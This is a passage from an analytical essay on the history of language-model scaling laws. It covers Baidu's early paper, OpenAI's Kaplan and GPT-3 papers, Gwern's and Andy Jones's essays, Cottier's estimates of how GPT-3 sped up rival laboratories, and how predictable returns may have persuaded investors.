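The value of a lower error was also less clear in 2017. A neural network usually did one job, so a better translation model meant a better translation product, and the company could stop when the product was good enough. OpenAI published its first GPT model in June 2018. It learned to predict text, and developers could then adapt it to many tasks with a little extra training. After that, lowering a language model's loss looked more like improving many products at once. The Baidu paper had reported a language-model curve when there was still little reason to care about it more than the other three curves.

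Many people also seem to have missed Baidu's paper altogether. Contrary Research, an investment research firm, writes that Kaplan's team first proposed scaling laws for language models in 2020, and the earliest hints it mentions are in two papers from 2019. Baidu's paper had already covered language modelling as one of its four fields.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen mentioned the Baidu paper as an example of the important research that Chinese companies occasionally release. He suspected that funding for surveillance technology and e-commerce was so plentiful in China that other areas suffered, though he admitted that a language barrier limited his view. His explanation does not cover the American companies, which could read the paper just as easily.

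Public funders were no more likely to act. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, imagines an applicant who asks for a $1 billion grant to train a very big neural network, promises no major theoretical advance and admits that the plan may not work. It says the proposal would be "dead on arrival" because grant-making agencies reward novelty, yet it considers this essentially the pitch that OpenAI made.

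Even so, the paper may have had some influence that is hard to see. Narang and his co-author Yanqi Zhou moved to Google and worked on T5, one of the largest language models of 2019. Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI, had worked on speech recognition at Baidu before either company published a scaling law. No publication policy can prevent people who have watched a curve hold for years in their own experiments from taking that confidence with them when they change jobs.

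### How much belief a training run needs

Evidence can also build up without any visible effect. The invented company that doubts scaling faces a $100 million run, a $1 billion prize and an even chance of carrying out the run successfully, so it should start once its managers put the chance that scaling works above 0.2. Suppose they begin at 0.05, and two independent papers then appear, each three times as likely to appear if scaling works as if it doesn't. The first paper raises their estimate to 0.14, which is too low to start the run. The second raises it to 0.32, and they go ahead. An observer would credit the decision to the second paper, although the first was equally strong evidence and the second would not have changed the decision without it. If the Kaplan paper did persuade anyone to scale, it may have done so partly because of what Baidu, Sutton and Rosenfeld had already published.

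How much belief a training run requires also depends on its price. *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts GPT-3's run at about $5 million at list prices for cloud computing, excluding the project's other costs. With the same $1 billion prize and the same team, a $5 million run is worth trying if the chance that scaling works is above 0.01. Google or Facebook could have paid for dozens of such runs but didn't. Their managers must have thought the chance was close to zero, thought the prize was much smaller than $1 billion, or never considered the question in these terms. Ordinary scepticism about whether a curve would continue does not explain why they didn't try.

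Doubt more likely came from the size of the payoff, which scaling laws don't estimate. If a somewhat better text predictor is worth only $20 million, the same $5 million run needs a probability of success above 0.5.

### What OpenAI believed and what it kept to itself

OpenAI believed in scaling before Baidu published. *The Openness of AI* recounts that in March 2017 OpenAI's leaders decided it could not remain a nonprofit, because a nonprofit could never obtain the enormous amounts of compute they expected to need. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes the strategy as a start-up's bet that it knows an important truth that others reject. OpenAI also had less to lose than its rivals if the bet failed, since it lacked DeepMind's funding and headcount and could never have beaten DeepMind by using DeepMind's methods.

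Outsiders could see this conviction before GPT-3 appeared. The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office and wrote *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), which MIT Technology Review published in February 2020. She reported that the staff voted every year on when artificial general intelligence would arrive, and that half of them expected it within 15 years. She also described one theory that the techniques to reach it already exist and developers only have to scale and assemble them, and another that deep learning will not be enough and the field needs a new paradigm. Most researchers were somewhere in between, but OpenAI was almost entirely on the side of scaling. Most of its breakthroughs had come from putting far more compute into techniques that other laboratories had developed.

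Rivals who read that article learned that OpenAI was betting on scale, three months before they saw the results. A competitor's belief in something is some evidence for it, though weak evidence if you think the competitor is foolish.

The article also describes OpenAI's secrecy. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) highlighted Hao's finding that OpenAI operated differently behind closed doors from what it professed in public. OpenAI reportedly kept its scaling results private for about six months before posting the Kaplan paper, because it saw them as a competitive advantage. If that is right, the secrecy began in the middle of 2019. By then the Baidu paper had been public for about a year and a half, and Rosenfeld and colleagues posted theirs before the six months were over. OpenAI could therefore no longer keep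 the general claim secret, but it could still hide how well the claim held for Transformers and how much money it was prepared to bet on it.

Such a delay would suggest that OpenAI expected rivals to act on the results once they saw them. It may have overestimated how persuasive a graph would be. Baidu's finding went largely unused for two years because people overlooked or doubted it, even though nobody was hiding it. That is about four times as long as OpenAI reportedly kept its results secret.

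### Gwern's case that rivals lacked conviction

*The Scaling Hypothesis* makes the fullest argument from 2020 that belief in scaling was scarcer than knowledge of it. Gwern, a pseudonymous independent researcher and essayist, wrote it in the months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. He asked whether Google's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, might be training something similar, since they had the hardware, the budgets and the people. "But I think they lack a vision," he wrote, because they did not believe in the scaling hypothesis as Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI did. The essay also quotes Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, on the earlier history of neural networks, when the ideas existed but researchers lacked data, compute and the conviction that combining them would work.

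Gwern gave different reasons for the two laboratories' doubts. He considered Google Brain too practical to spend much on speculation, and thought it built very large models mainly when it could expect to use them in a product such as Google Translate. DeepMind, in his account, held a weak form of the scaling hypothesis. It expected to reach general intelligence by finding the right algorithms piece by piece, as if reconstructing a brain, and scaling up each piece after finding it. According to the strong form, a design that scales already exists, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as developers train larger versions of it.

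DeepMind plainly believed that compute helps, since it spent heavily on AlphaGo Zero and on AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II. But if Gwern is right, it doubted that compute was the main thing missing. The Kaplan paper bears only indirectly on that doubt, because a laboratory can accept every curve in the paper and still think that language models are the wrong thing to scale.

Gwern thought competitors could copy GPT-3 relatively easily if they wanted to, although he warned readers never to underestimate the "tweaking and special sauce" involved. They would also need the courage to try, which he thought money and chips could not supply. He estimated that a model with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million, a small sum compared with other projects the same companies funded, such as Google's self-driving cars.

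Gwern's evidence was thin, though. He inferred what the laboratories believed from their publications and from the scorn for scaling among researchers on Twitter. Large companies often say nothing about a model until long after they have trained it, and the people who post opinions don't necessarily set budgets. Beliefs also varied within a laboratory. Sutton had written *The Bitter Lesson* while working for DeepMind, and Gwern was unsure whether Shane Legg, one of its founders, shared the outlook he attributed to the company.

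A company does not have to accept the scaling hypothesis to build bigger models. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters in 2019, and Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, with 17 billion, in early 2020. Neither needed a theory of intelligence to justify this, because both could see that larger models did better and that they could afford to build one. They would presumably have kept building larger models as chips got cheaper. On this view, conviction let OpenAI make its models a hundred times larger in one step, while others would have got there gradually, at most a few years later.

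Gwern would reply that companies can ignore an obvious improvement for a very long time. He cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1998 that powerful enough supercomputers would exist well before AI researchers were allowed to use them, and that AI would have to wait until the machines were cheap. The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition came from a graduate student with two gaming graphics cards that cost about $500 each. Institutions with far better hardware could have done the same work years earlier.

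### Why the curves alone did not persuade

Gwern's doubts illustrate the gap between knowing about scaling and believing in it. He had read the scaling papers and was far more sympathetic to them than most people, yet he admits in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that he expected the curves to bend. Several large models of 2019 and early 2020, including T5 and Turing-NLG, had given him the impression that returns were already shrinking, and he thought that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. GPT-3 was well past that size and stayed on the trend. If the Kaplan paper did not fully convince such a sympathetic reader, it is unlikely to have convinced a sceptical executive.

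Gwern also doubted what a lower loss would mean. The argument for training on text alone is that a perfect predictor would have to understand what it reads. To predict the end of a detective story, for example, it would have to work out who did it. Gwern called the argument logically impeccable but said it had never struck him as convincing. He thought the necessary understanding might require more text than exists, a model far too large to build, or a different kind of network.

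His illustration of how a model learns shows why a loss curve makes progress look less impressive than it is. He measures the loss in bits per character, using rough figures as examples. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits, and one that has learned how common each letter is needs about 5. Once it knows its vocabulary it needs 3 or 4, and at around 2 its sentences start to make sense. After that the improvements are tiny. A model that always gets "he" and "she" right improves by less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses, although any human reader would notice the difference. Keeping track of whether a character is alive or dead lowers the loss even less. People score about 0.7, so on this account most of what we would call intelligence lies in the last small stretch of the curve, which looks almost flat.

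Few readers could have inferred GPT-3's abilities from the published numbers. The most surprising was its ability to learn a new task from a few examples in its input, with no further training. Gwern knew of nobody who had quantitatively predicted that this ability would appear at that size. In December 2020, he added that almost no researcher would go on record about what models with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters could do.

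The GPT-3 paper met "no fanfare and much scoffing", as Gwern recalled two years later in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. The common view was that OpenAI had spent a great deal to get moderately better scores. Opinion changed in the six months after the paper's release because people saw the model work, once OpenAI let some outsiders use it and samples of its writing circulated. The scaling laws had not changed in that time, but researchers began to explain that the result had been obvious all along.

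By 2022, the gap between the best AI and the AI most people encountered had become unusually wide. Gwern complained that year that critics still judged AI by free translation services and automatic video captions, which ran on old or cheap systems. Anyone who knew AI only from such products would have found the scaling papers' claims hard to believe.

Some researchers who know the scaling curves well still accept the trend but doubt the larger hypothesis. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that there is little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, but that some leading researchers think it a dead end anyway. Yann LeCun said, while he was still chief AI scientist at Meta, that scaling language models would not by itself lead to human-level AI. Sutskever, Gwern's example of a believer in 2020, now calls the years from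 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and says that the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers".

### Gwern's forecast and his corrections

Gwern did not expect his essay, or GPT-3 itself, to change much. *The Scaling Hypothesis* predicted that few organisations would alter their research philosophies, "much less kick off an ‘arms race’". He thought scaling was too unpopular an idea, and too hard to prove except by doing it. He kept a count of the days since the GPT-3 paper, and on 26 October 2020, day 152, no company had announced a model near GPT-3's size or even one larger than Turing-NLG. He left out "mixture-of-experts" models such as Google's GShard, whose parameter counts are not comparable because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

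Five months was too short a test, because a company that decided in June 2020 to copy GPT-3 would have needed time to assemble the data, write the software and find the chips, and might then have kept quiet about the result. While Gwern was counting, DeepMind, one of the two laboratories he thought lacked vision, was within weeks of starting a training run larger than GPT-3's. It trained the model, Gopher, in November and December 2020 and announced it only in December 2021.

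In May 2022 Gwern reported that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3, that Facebook was releasing one publicly, and that DeepMind and Google Brain were both making scaling a priority. Yet he still called scaling a minority paradigm, saying that the overwhelming majority of deep learning researchers had no interest in it and many were extremely hostile to it. He said that critics felt outnumbered only because they now saw any believers at all. These observations can both be true, because the laboratories that could afford large runs had taken up scaling, and a handful of people in such a laboratory are enough to start one.

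He also predicted that over the next two years the biggest companies would keep their models from users for fear of bad publicity. A later note in the text calls this "the most important wrong prediction". OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success panicked the large companies into releasing their own models. He called this a "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 launch of the first satellite, which shocked the United States into a space race. He did not blame himself much for the mistake, writing that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen how popular a somewhat improved model with a convenient web page would be, partly because ordinary people do not know in advance what will convince them.

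*The Scaling Hypothesis* also has a correction. In the original text, Gwern asks whether GPT-3 will start an arms race in which people will soon be calmly discussing models a hundred times larger that also learn from video and images and act in the world. In October 2025 Gwern added "Roughly, yes". The question combines a race with a list of technical predictions, so it is unclear how much of it Gwern was endorsing. If the answer is about the race, it is slightly at odds with the note on ChatGPT, which credits a product released two and a half years after GPT-3.

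The two notes are easier to reconcile if we distinguish degrees of belief. In 2022 Gwern expected a $10 million training run to become an ordinary operating expense. Spending that much takes moderate confidence that bigger models are better, which a research director could get from the papers and GPT-3. To spend billions and reorganise a company around language models, a chief executive has to believe the payoff will be large, and a product with millions of users is much better evidence of that than a scaling law.

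### What the essays added to the published data

In his essay, Gwern put OpenAI's curves beside the price of a larger run, named the organisations that could afford one, and in effect told them what they were missing. A busy executive would have had trouble getting that from the Kaplan paper. His argument that OpenAI's rivals were failing to compete was also an argument that they should, so if he was right that they lacked conviction, the essay was giving them some.

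Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher, was more explicit about the danger. In his July 2020 post *Are we in an AI overhang?*, he defined an overhang as a situation in which people have been able to build a far more powerful system for some time but have not realised it. He compared GPT-3's cost of a few million dollars with the tens of billions that the largest technology companies spend on research and equipment. He concluded that GPT-3 would, within months, trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook.

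Jones and Gwern agreed about the money but disagreed about the people who controlled it. Jones correctly predicted much larger training runs but expected them too soon. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released four years after his post, took about 120 times the compute of GPT-3. The delay does not prove that disbelief was the obstacle, since a run of that size also needs chips, data centres and software that did not exist in 2020.

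Executives also probably didn't need either essay to ask why a competitor had something their own company did not, because GPT-3 was reason enough to ask. Even then, they might not act, just as carmakers knew for many years that electric cars were coming and were still slow to build them.

There is little evidence that people who controlled budgets read these two essays in 2020. The essays circulated among researchers and people worried about AI risk, some of whom worked at the laboratories in question or later joined them. Because the essays appeared within months of GPT-3, any company that changed course afterwards could have been responding to the model instead. An essay might have helped someone who believed in scaling win an argument inside a company, but such conversations leave few public records.

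The readership of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024, is better documented. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, extended the trends in compute and algorithmic efficiency for a few more years and argued that artificial general intelligence by 2027 was strikingly plausible. Ivanka Trump publicly recommended the essay that September, and Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund of the same name with backing from Stripe's founders, Patrick and John Collison. Influential people clearly read the essay, but the largest companies were already spending billions on scaling, so it had far fewer doubters to convert than an essay in 2020 did. By then it was public knowledge that scaling works, and the secrets Aschenbrenner most wanted the laboratories to protect were their algorithms and model weights.

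## Whether publication led rival laboratories to scale up

In the two years or so after OpenAI announced GPT-3, about ten other companies and research groups trained language models on a similar scale. Some would have done so anyway. To judge the effect of OpenAI's publications, we need to know how much sooner these models arrived because of them, and which publication was responsible.

The fullest evidence comes from Ben Cottier's case studies, which Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* summarises. They rest on one researcher's estimates, many of them rough, and he gives wide intervals.

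### How Cottier studied the followers

Cottier studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3, and surveyed others more briefly. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text, used all of its parameters for each token, and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's compute. Seven of the nine qualified. The other two, PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B, seemed to be failed attempts to build such a model. For each model he recorded the compute, the cost, the team size, what the developer published, and what helped or hindered the project.

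The work took about 500 hours, mostly between April and August 2022. Cottier relied on public documents and on interviews or emails with about 30 people, about 17 with experience developing large language models and about 13 AI governance researchers. His 90% intervals are personal judgements, often the range he would have been willing to bet on.

Cottier mostly failed to get information from the people who had built the nine models. The exceptions were developers of Gopher, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM, an open model that the company Hugging Face built with many outside collaborators. They included nobody who had worked on PaLM, Google's largest model at the time. Cottier also admitted that he knew almost nothing about what DeepMind and Google were planning when GPT-3 came out, which matters because his main finding is about those two companies.

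### What DeepMind and Google were missing

Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3. They had apparently not built one because they did not see how useful such models are, or how predictably the models improve with scale. Once they learned this from GPT-3, they built Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. He doubted that anything else OpenAI published about GPT-3 made much difference to either company.

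If he is right, these two were the closest real cases to the invented company that has money and good engineers but doubts that scaling will be worth the investment. But the usefulness of scaling and its predictability are separate lessons, and the Kaplan paper taught only the second. The GPT-3 paper showed the abilities and also plotted the loss of models of several sizes, extending OpenAI's trend to roughly 100 times more compute, so a manager could learn both lessons from it without reading the Kaplan paper.

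There is fairly good evidence that Google had the resources to scale up earlier. Iulia Turc, a former Google Research engineer who had worked on language models, told Cottier that Google clearly could have reached GPT-3's scale before OpenAI did, but that it might not have been a priority. In January 2020 Google announced Meena, a chatbot that took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Google was therefore already willing to use a third of GPT-3's compute on a language model, though Meena was fairly small and learned from conversations. This fits Gwern's picture of a laboratory that scaled up when it could see a product.

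In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay written soon after ChatGPT came out, a former DeepMind employee gave a different explanation for the company's delay. The essay assumes that DeepMind had the technical ability. DeepMind's famous projects had clear targets, such as beating the best Go players or predicting the shapes of proteins. GPT-3 had no such target, and nobody knew in advance how much training it would need to be impressive. The essay also argues that a laboratory whose researchers want papers in elite journals and conferences is unlikely to put a large share of its resources into something reviewers may dismiss as "just engineering".

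According to the essay, DeepMind was unwilling to bet on scaling, and a published curve could do little to change that. A rival's success could do more, because it showed that scaling had already worked once. However, the essay was written in hindsight, and it does not mention that DeepMind had trained Gopher by the end of 2020. Since DeepMind managed this within seven months of its rival's announcement, it was probably close to doing it anyway.

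### Publicity first, compute last

Cottier ranked the accelerating factors in these projects, meaning things a developer could do without but that made a project easier or more likely. He put publicity about GPT-3's abilities first, then sponsorship of compute by other organisations, then open-source software for training large models. He ranked the cost of compute as the biggest obstacle, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the right machine-learning and engineering experience.

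The cost figures support the order of the obstacles. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost OpenAI about $12 million (90% interval $5 million to $33 million), and that failed attempts and preliminary experiments brought the total compute cost to about $49 million. He estimated that compute cost about 16 times as much as the team's salaries in the average project (interval 3 to 81). He was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3, every publicly known model of its kind came from a company with more than $10 million in capital or from a partnership that included one.

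Compute ranks as the main obstacle across all the developers together, even though DeepMind and Google lacked only an insight. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers that wanted to replicate GPT-3, had believed in scaling from the start but could not get enough chips. The cloud company CoreWeave eventually gave it free computing time, and it trained a model with 20 billion parameters. Publicity about GPT-3 could have made up for the missing chips only by attracting a sponsor.

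The case for ranking publicity first is weaker. Cottier defined hype as attention combined with a belief that something is promising, so his definition covers anyone who read the GPT-3 paper and was impressed. He could not tell whether the leading laboratories had responded to inside knowledge, the paper or the excitement afterwards, and he was very uncertain whether the excitement had strongly influenced any particular laboratory's decisions.

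### Three estimates that are easy to confuse

Cottier gives three figures for timing, and they answer different questions:

- If OpenAI had not published the relevant papers, another developer would have found either the scaling laws or a model with GPT-3's abilities about 6 months later (90% interval 1 to 18 months).
- Knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on scaling language models by about 6 months (1 to 18 months).
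- GPT-3 appeared about 11 months earlier than experts would have expected (5 to 17 months).

Only the second estimates how much faster particular rivals scaled up than they would have without the publication. The third measures how surprising the result was, and a surprising result can fail to change anyone's plans.

The three figures also rest on much the same evidence. Cottier started from the 11 months and lowered it to 6, partly because Turc had found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising, and partly because interest in such models had been growing since 2018. He widened the interval because he knew little about the companies' plans. He then reused the 6-month estimate and its interval for the question about independent discovery.

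That last step doesn't fit Cottier's own dates. Gopher, which he thinks was the first model from anyone else to outperform GPT-3, finished training in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. If GPT-3 had sped DeepMind up by six months, Gopher would have been ready in about June 2021 without it. No other company is known to have matched GPT-3 before May 2021, even with GPT-3 to copy. The wait for a second model of that kind would therefore have been about a year, which is well inside Cottier's interval but twice his central figure. Six months is easier to believe for the scaling laws, since Rosenfeld and colleagues had already come close to them in 2019.

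### Where the 11 months came from

The 11 months is a weighted average of three estimates of when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3:

| Basis of the estimate | Months after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | 25 | 0.3 |
| Upper range of the same trend | 2 | 0.5 |
| One researcher's remark | 12 | 0.2 |
| Weighted average | 11 | |

To estimate when the average trend would have reached GPT-3's compute, Cottier extended five trend lines on a chart of past training runs from the research group Epoch, judging at least some of them by eye. The lines reached that level 9, 17, 22, 33 and 75 months after GPT-3 appeared, and the weights he chose gave an average of 25 months. The 75-month line was noisy and got a weight of only 0.1, but it contributed more than seven of the 25 months. Without it, the average would have been about 19 months.

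Cottier recognised that an average trend is a poor guide to the largest model of its day. He noticed that models with ten times the compute of the trend line were common, so he also checked when the line would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute. It would do so in late July 2020, two months after GPT-3 was announced, so by that measure GPT-3 was hardly early.

The remark came from an anonymous researcher at an AI safety laboratory, who thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories towards scaling about a year earlier than they otherwise would have. This is an opinion about GPT-3's effect, so Cottier had to treat it as indirect evidence of what people had expected. He also cited it as evidence for the six-month speed-up, although he says he gave it only a small weight in the 11-month figure.

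The same chart thus yields 2 months or 25, depending on how one reads it. If Cottier had swapped the weights of those two readings, the average would have been more than 15 months.

Cottier's interval is also too narrow. He allowed 10 months either side of each estimate, which is the standard deviation of four of the trend lines. For a normal distribution, that range covers about 68% of cases. Covering 90% takes about 16 months either side, which would widen the combined interval from 5–17 months to roughly 1–21. Even the wider interval is correct only if the three estimates are independent, and two of them come from the same chart. Cottier noted this overlap and said the interval should probably be wider.

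### Geoffrey Irving and DeepMind's earlier start

The most direct testimony comes from Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". If "soon" means within a few months, the work began before GPT-3, and either before the Kaplan paper or at about the same time.

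The original purpose was safety research, as Irving told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022). At OpenAI, he, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had been designing methods in which people and machines talk through a problem. In one, called debate, two models argue and a person judges who is right. They had tried these ideas only in thought experiments and toy models, and wanted to see whether they worked in real language. Irving took that programme to DeepMind, where it again involved scaling up models before adapting them to the safety methods. He accepted that such work also improves AI capabilities and might speed up the arrival of general AI.

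DeepMind, then, came to large language models partly through a researcher who changed employers and already had a reason to want them. He did not have to disclose any secrets. Anthropic is a clearer case. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and some of them had worked on the scaling laws and GPT-3, so they did not need to read about either.

Irving's statement supports only the moderate claim that GPT-3 gave an existing DeepMind project a push. That might mean a bigger budget, more staff or more impatient managers, any of which could explain why DeepMind scaled up to 280 billion parameters. Cottier infers that DeepMind would otherwise have built such a model later. Irving did not say how much later, or make clear whether the push came from rumours before GPT-3's release, the paper or the publicity. Still, he was in a position to know and, as a DeepMind researcher, had no obvious motive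 to exaggerate OpenAI's influence.

### The paper or the demonstrations

The dates allow a partial test of which publication mattered. OpenAI posted the Kaplan paper on 23 January 2020 and the GPT-3 paper on 28 May. It tried to avoid hype about GPT-3 by publishing no blog post and discussing the model's weaknesses at length in the paper. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% or 2% of their later peak until 11 July. Then people with access to OpenAI's API, an online service that lets outside programs send text to the model, began to post about what it could do. Searches peaked in the week of 19 July.

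Toby Shevlane, whose research Cottier used, downloaded about 63,000 tweets that mentioned GPT-3 between 12 and 22 July. The number rose from almost zero to about 900 every three hours, and the most popular tweets showed the model writing working software. OpenAI had been cautious with the paper, but within two months it let outsiders publicize the result far more effectively.

DeepMind trained Gopher over 920 hours in November and December 2020, more than five months after the GPT-3 paper and more than three months after the demonstrations. Meta later completed a similar project in 78 days, including 33 days of training, so DeepMind could have been reacting to either the paper or the demonstrations. Its language-model researchers would surely have read the paper within days, while senior managers may well have needed to see the demonstrations.

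For four months, the Kaplan paper was the best public evidence for scaling. Cottier thought this was just about enough time for a developer with experience of GPT-2-sized models to prepare, train and publish a model as large as GPT-3, but none did. Four months is a short time, and a company might reasonably have waited for more evidence. But no rival developer in Cottier's study gave the Kaplan paper as its reason for scaling up, whereas Irving did mention GPT-3.

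If OpenAI had released GPT-3 but kept the Kaplan paper to itself, rivals would still have seen the model's abilities and that the scaling curve continued. They would have lost mainly the details of how to divide compute. If OpenAI had published the Kaplan paper but kept GPT-3 secret, rivals would have had better evidence of a kind that most of them had already ignored. The scaling laws probably influenced rivals mostly by persuading OpenAI to build GPT-3, which did not require OpenAI to publish them.

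### What the other laboratories did

Cottier's survey gives these approximate dates for when each developer finished training. The comparisons with GPT-3 are his judgements from 2022, and several compare models in different languages.

| Model | Developer | Finished training | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and Chinese partners | October 2020 | Worse |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | Better |
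| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | Possibly similar |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | June 2021 | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | July 2021 | Better |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | July 2021 | Probably similar |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | September 2021 | Probably similar |
| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | Better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | Similar |

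Outsiders saw these events in a different order. DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year, until *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) announced it on 8 December 2021. Cottier estimated that the paper could have been ready nine months sooner. Anyone who judged laboratories' responses to GPT-3 by public announcements would have missed the fastest one. The table may have similar gaps, because it leaves out any model that a company never announced.

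Google took 18 months to catch up, which suggests that it lacked more than an insight. If an insight were all it needed, it should have caught up a few months after the demonstrations of July 2020. Cottier suggests that Google was paying less attention to scaling than DeepMind, and DeepMind less than OpenAI. He concluded that paying attention to information matters as much as publishing it. This is plausible, but PaLM was also a much bigger project than GPT-3, with 540 billion parameters and about eight times the compute. In the meantime, Google had also trained a 137-billion-parameter model, some time before September 2021.

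Microsoft's case is weak evidence about the effect of publication. The company had supplied OpenAI with the computers for GPT-3 and had held the record for the largest language model before that, so it hardly needed a paper to learn about scaling. Cottier did not see its 2021 model as a strong change in priorities, although he doubted that Microsoft and Nvidia would have scaled up so far if GPT-3 had been a disappointment. AI21 Labs is a more informative case. It had reportedly raised only $34.5 million, so a training run costing several million was a major commitment, and like OpenAI it sold access to the finished model through an API.

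### China and South Korea

Chinese laboratories reacted quickly, at first on a small scale. Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town* reports that researchers at Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released a Chinese language model about six months after GPT-3. It had 2.6 billion parameters, about a seventieth of GPT-3's. Huawei's PanGu-α, announced soon afterwards, had about 200 billion.

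PanGu-α was bigger than GPT-3 but used only about a sixth of the training compute. It was trained on about 40 billion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion. Even under the Kaplan paper's rule, which favoured large models, the right size for that much compute would have been only about 80 billion parameters. Huawei and its partners may have set out to match GPT-3's best-known figure, its parameter count. Cottier thinks they more likely ran out of time or money, or hit a technical problem they could not fix, in which case they did not intend to train such a large model on so little data.

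Parameter counts attracted attention. When DeepMind announced Gopher, Fortune (2021) compared its size with that of GPT-3, a Google model with 1.6 trillion parameters and an Alibaba model with 10 trillion. The last two were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each input, so their counts aren't directly comparable with the others. A company that learned about scaling from such comparisons would have learned a cruder lesson than the one in OpenAI's papers, which stress that model size, training text and compute have to grow together.

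Publicity may have had a particularly strong effect in East Asia. GPT-3 accounted for a larger share of Google searches in China than in any other country. South Korea came second, at about a third of the Chinese level, and the United States came 17th. In South Korea, Naver introduced new supercomputers in October 2020, three months after searches peaked, and announced HyperCLOVA the following May. But mainland China blocks Google, so the Chinese data may represent a small and unusual group of users. Naver could also have ordered its computers before GPT-3 became public.

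### Meta's late replication

A company can know about a result for a long time before acting on it, as Meta did with GPT-3. Meta had the money and the chips and could read everything OpenAI published, yet it did not finish its own version until 20 months after GPT-3 was announced. The project itself took only 78 days. By then, better chips and open-source software had made the work easier. Cottier estimated that the final run cost $1.7 million, a seventh of the $12 million OpenAI had paid, though Meta could easily have afforded $12 million in 2020.

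When Meta eventually offered the weights of OPT-175B to researchers who applied for them, it said that OpenAI and others were restricting access to their models, which kept researchers from studying the models' faults. By this account, Meta was responding more to OpenAI's restrictions than to what OpenAI had revealed.

Cottier first counted OPT-175B as a successful replication of GPT-3 because it scored only about 2% lower on 14 tests, but in January 2023 he added that it was very likely much less capable overall. *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* reaches the same conclusion about both OPT-175B and BLOOM, and counts only Google's PaLM as a success. So at Meta and Hugging Face, knowing that scaling works and having OpenAI's published details were not enough to match GPT-3. Cottier's finding that only the insight was missing is about DeepMind and Google, where it is better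 supported.

### What the followers cited, and what ChatGPT changed

The laboratories that followed OpenAI mostly point to GPT-3 in their own papers. Cottier notes that the Gopher paper describes the model as inspired by OpenAI's work on GPT-3. The paper also cites Kaplan and colleagues for the power law, and presents GPT-3 as the model that achieved the predicted gains. The PaLM and PanGu-α papers both say GPT-3 showed that a very large model can pick up tasks from a few examples. Citations are weak evidence of motive, because researchers are expected to cite the best-known earlier result, and because DeepMind published the Gopher paper a year after training the model.

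ChatGPT cannot have caused any of these projects, because OpenAI launched it in November 2022, after all of them had finished. It is a much better explanation for what companies did next. The former DeepMind employee wrote that DeepMind and Google now had to respond, and in April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. It is less clear whether ChatGPT prompted Meta's first Llama models, released in February 2023. Meta began training them in December 2022, only weeks after ChatGPT appeared, so it must have planned at least part of the work earlier.

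DeepSeek, one of the new Chinese companies that entered the field in 2023, described its first large models in the *DeepSeek LLM* paper of January 2024. Its researchers observed that the published scaling laws disagreed with one another, so they fitted their own before training a model with 67 billion parameters. They found that the best way to divide compute between model size and training text depended on the quality of the text. DeepSeek had already decided to scale by then, and was reading the Kaplan and Chinchilla papers to learn how.

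## Whether predictable returns persuaded investors

The people who approve funding for a large training run are mostly executives and investors, and they want to know what they will get for the money. Scaling laws seem to provide that information, because developers can use them to forecast the result of a large run from small, cheap ones. If investors trust the forecast, they face less uncertainty about what they are buying. Publishing the laws could therefore have sped up AI development by attracting money, even if rival researchers learned nothing from them.

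### How a forecast can change a decision

Suppose a developer asks an investor who has $200 million to put half of it into a training run. Without a forecast, the investor thinks the finished model is equally likely to be worth $240 million or nothing. That averages $120 million, an expected profit of $20 million. But the investor would end up with either $340 million or $100 million, and many people would turn that down. A common way to model this caution is to compare geometric means, which give extra weight to bad outcomes. The geometric mean of the two outcomes is √(340 × 100), or about $184 million, so an investor using this rule would decline and keep the $200 million.

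Now suppose the developer first spends $1 million of the investor's money on small models. Their results fall on a smooth curve, and the investor concludes that the big model is equally likely to be worth $100 million or $140 million. The average is still $120 million. The investor would end up with $199 million or $239 million, a geometric mean of about $218 million, so the investor funds the run. The forecast removed the chance of either a disastrous loss or a very large gain, without raising the model's average value.

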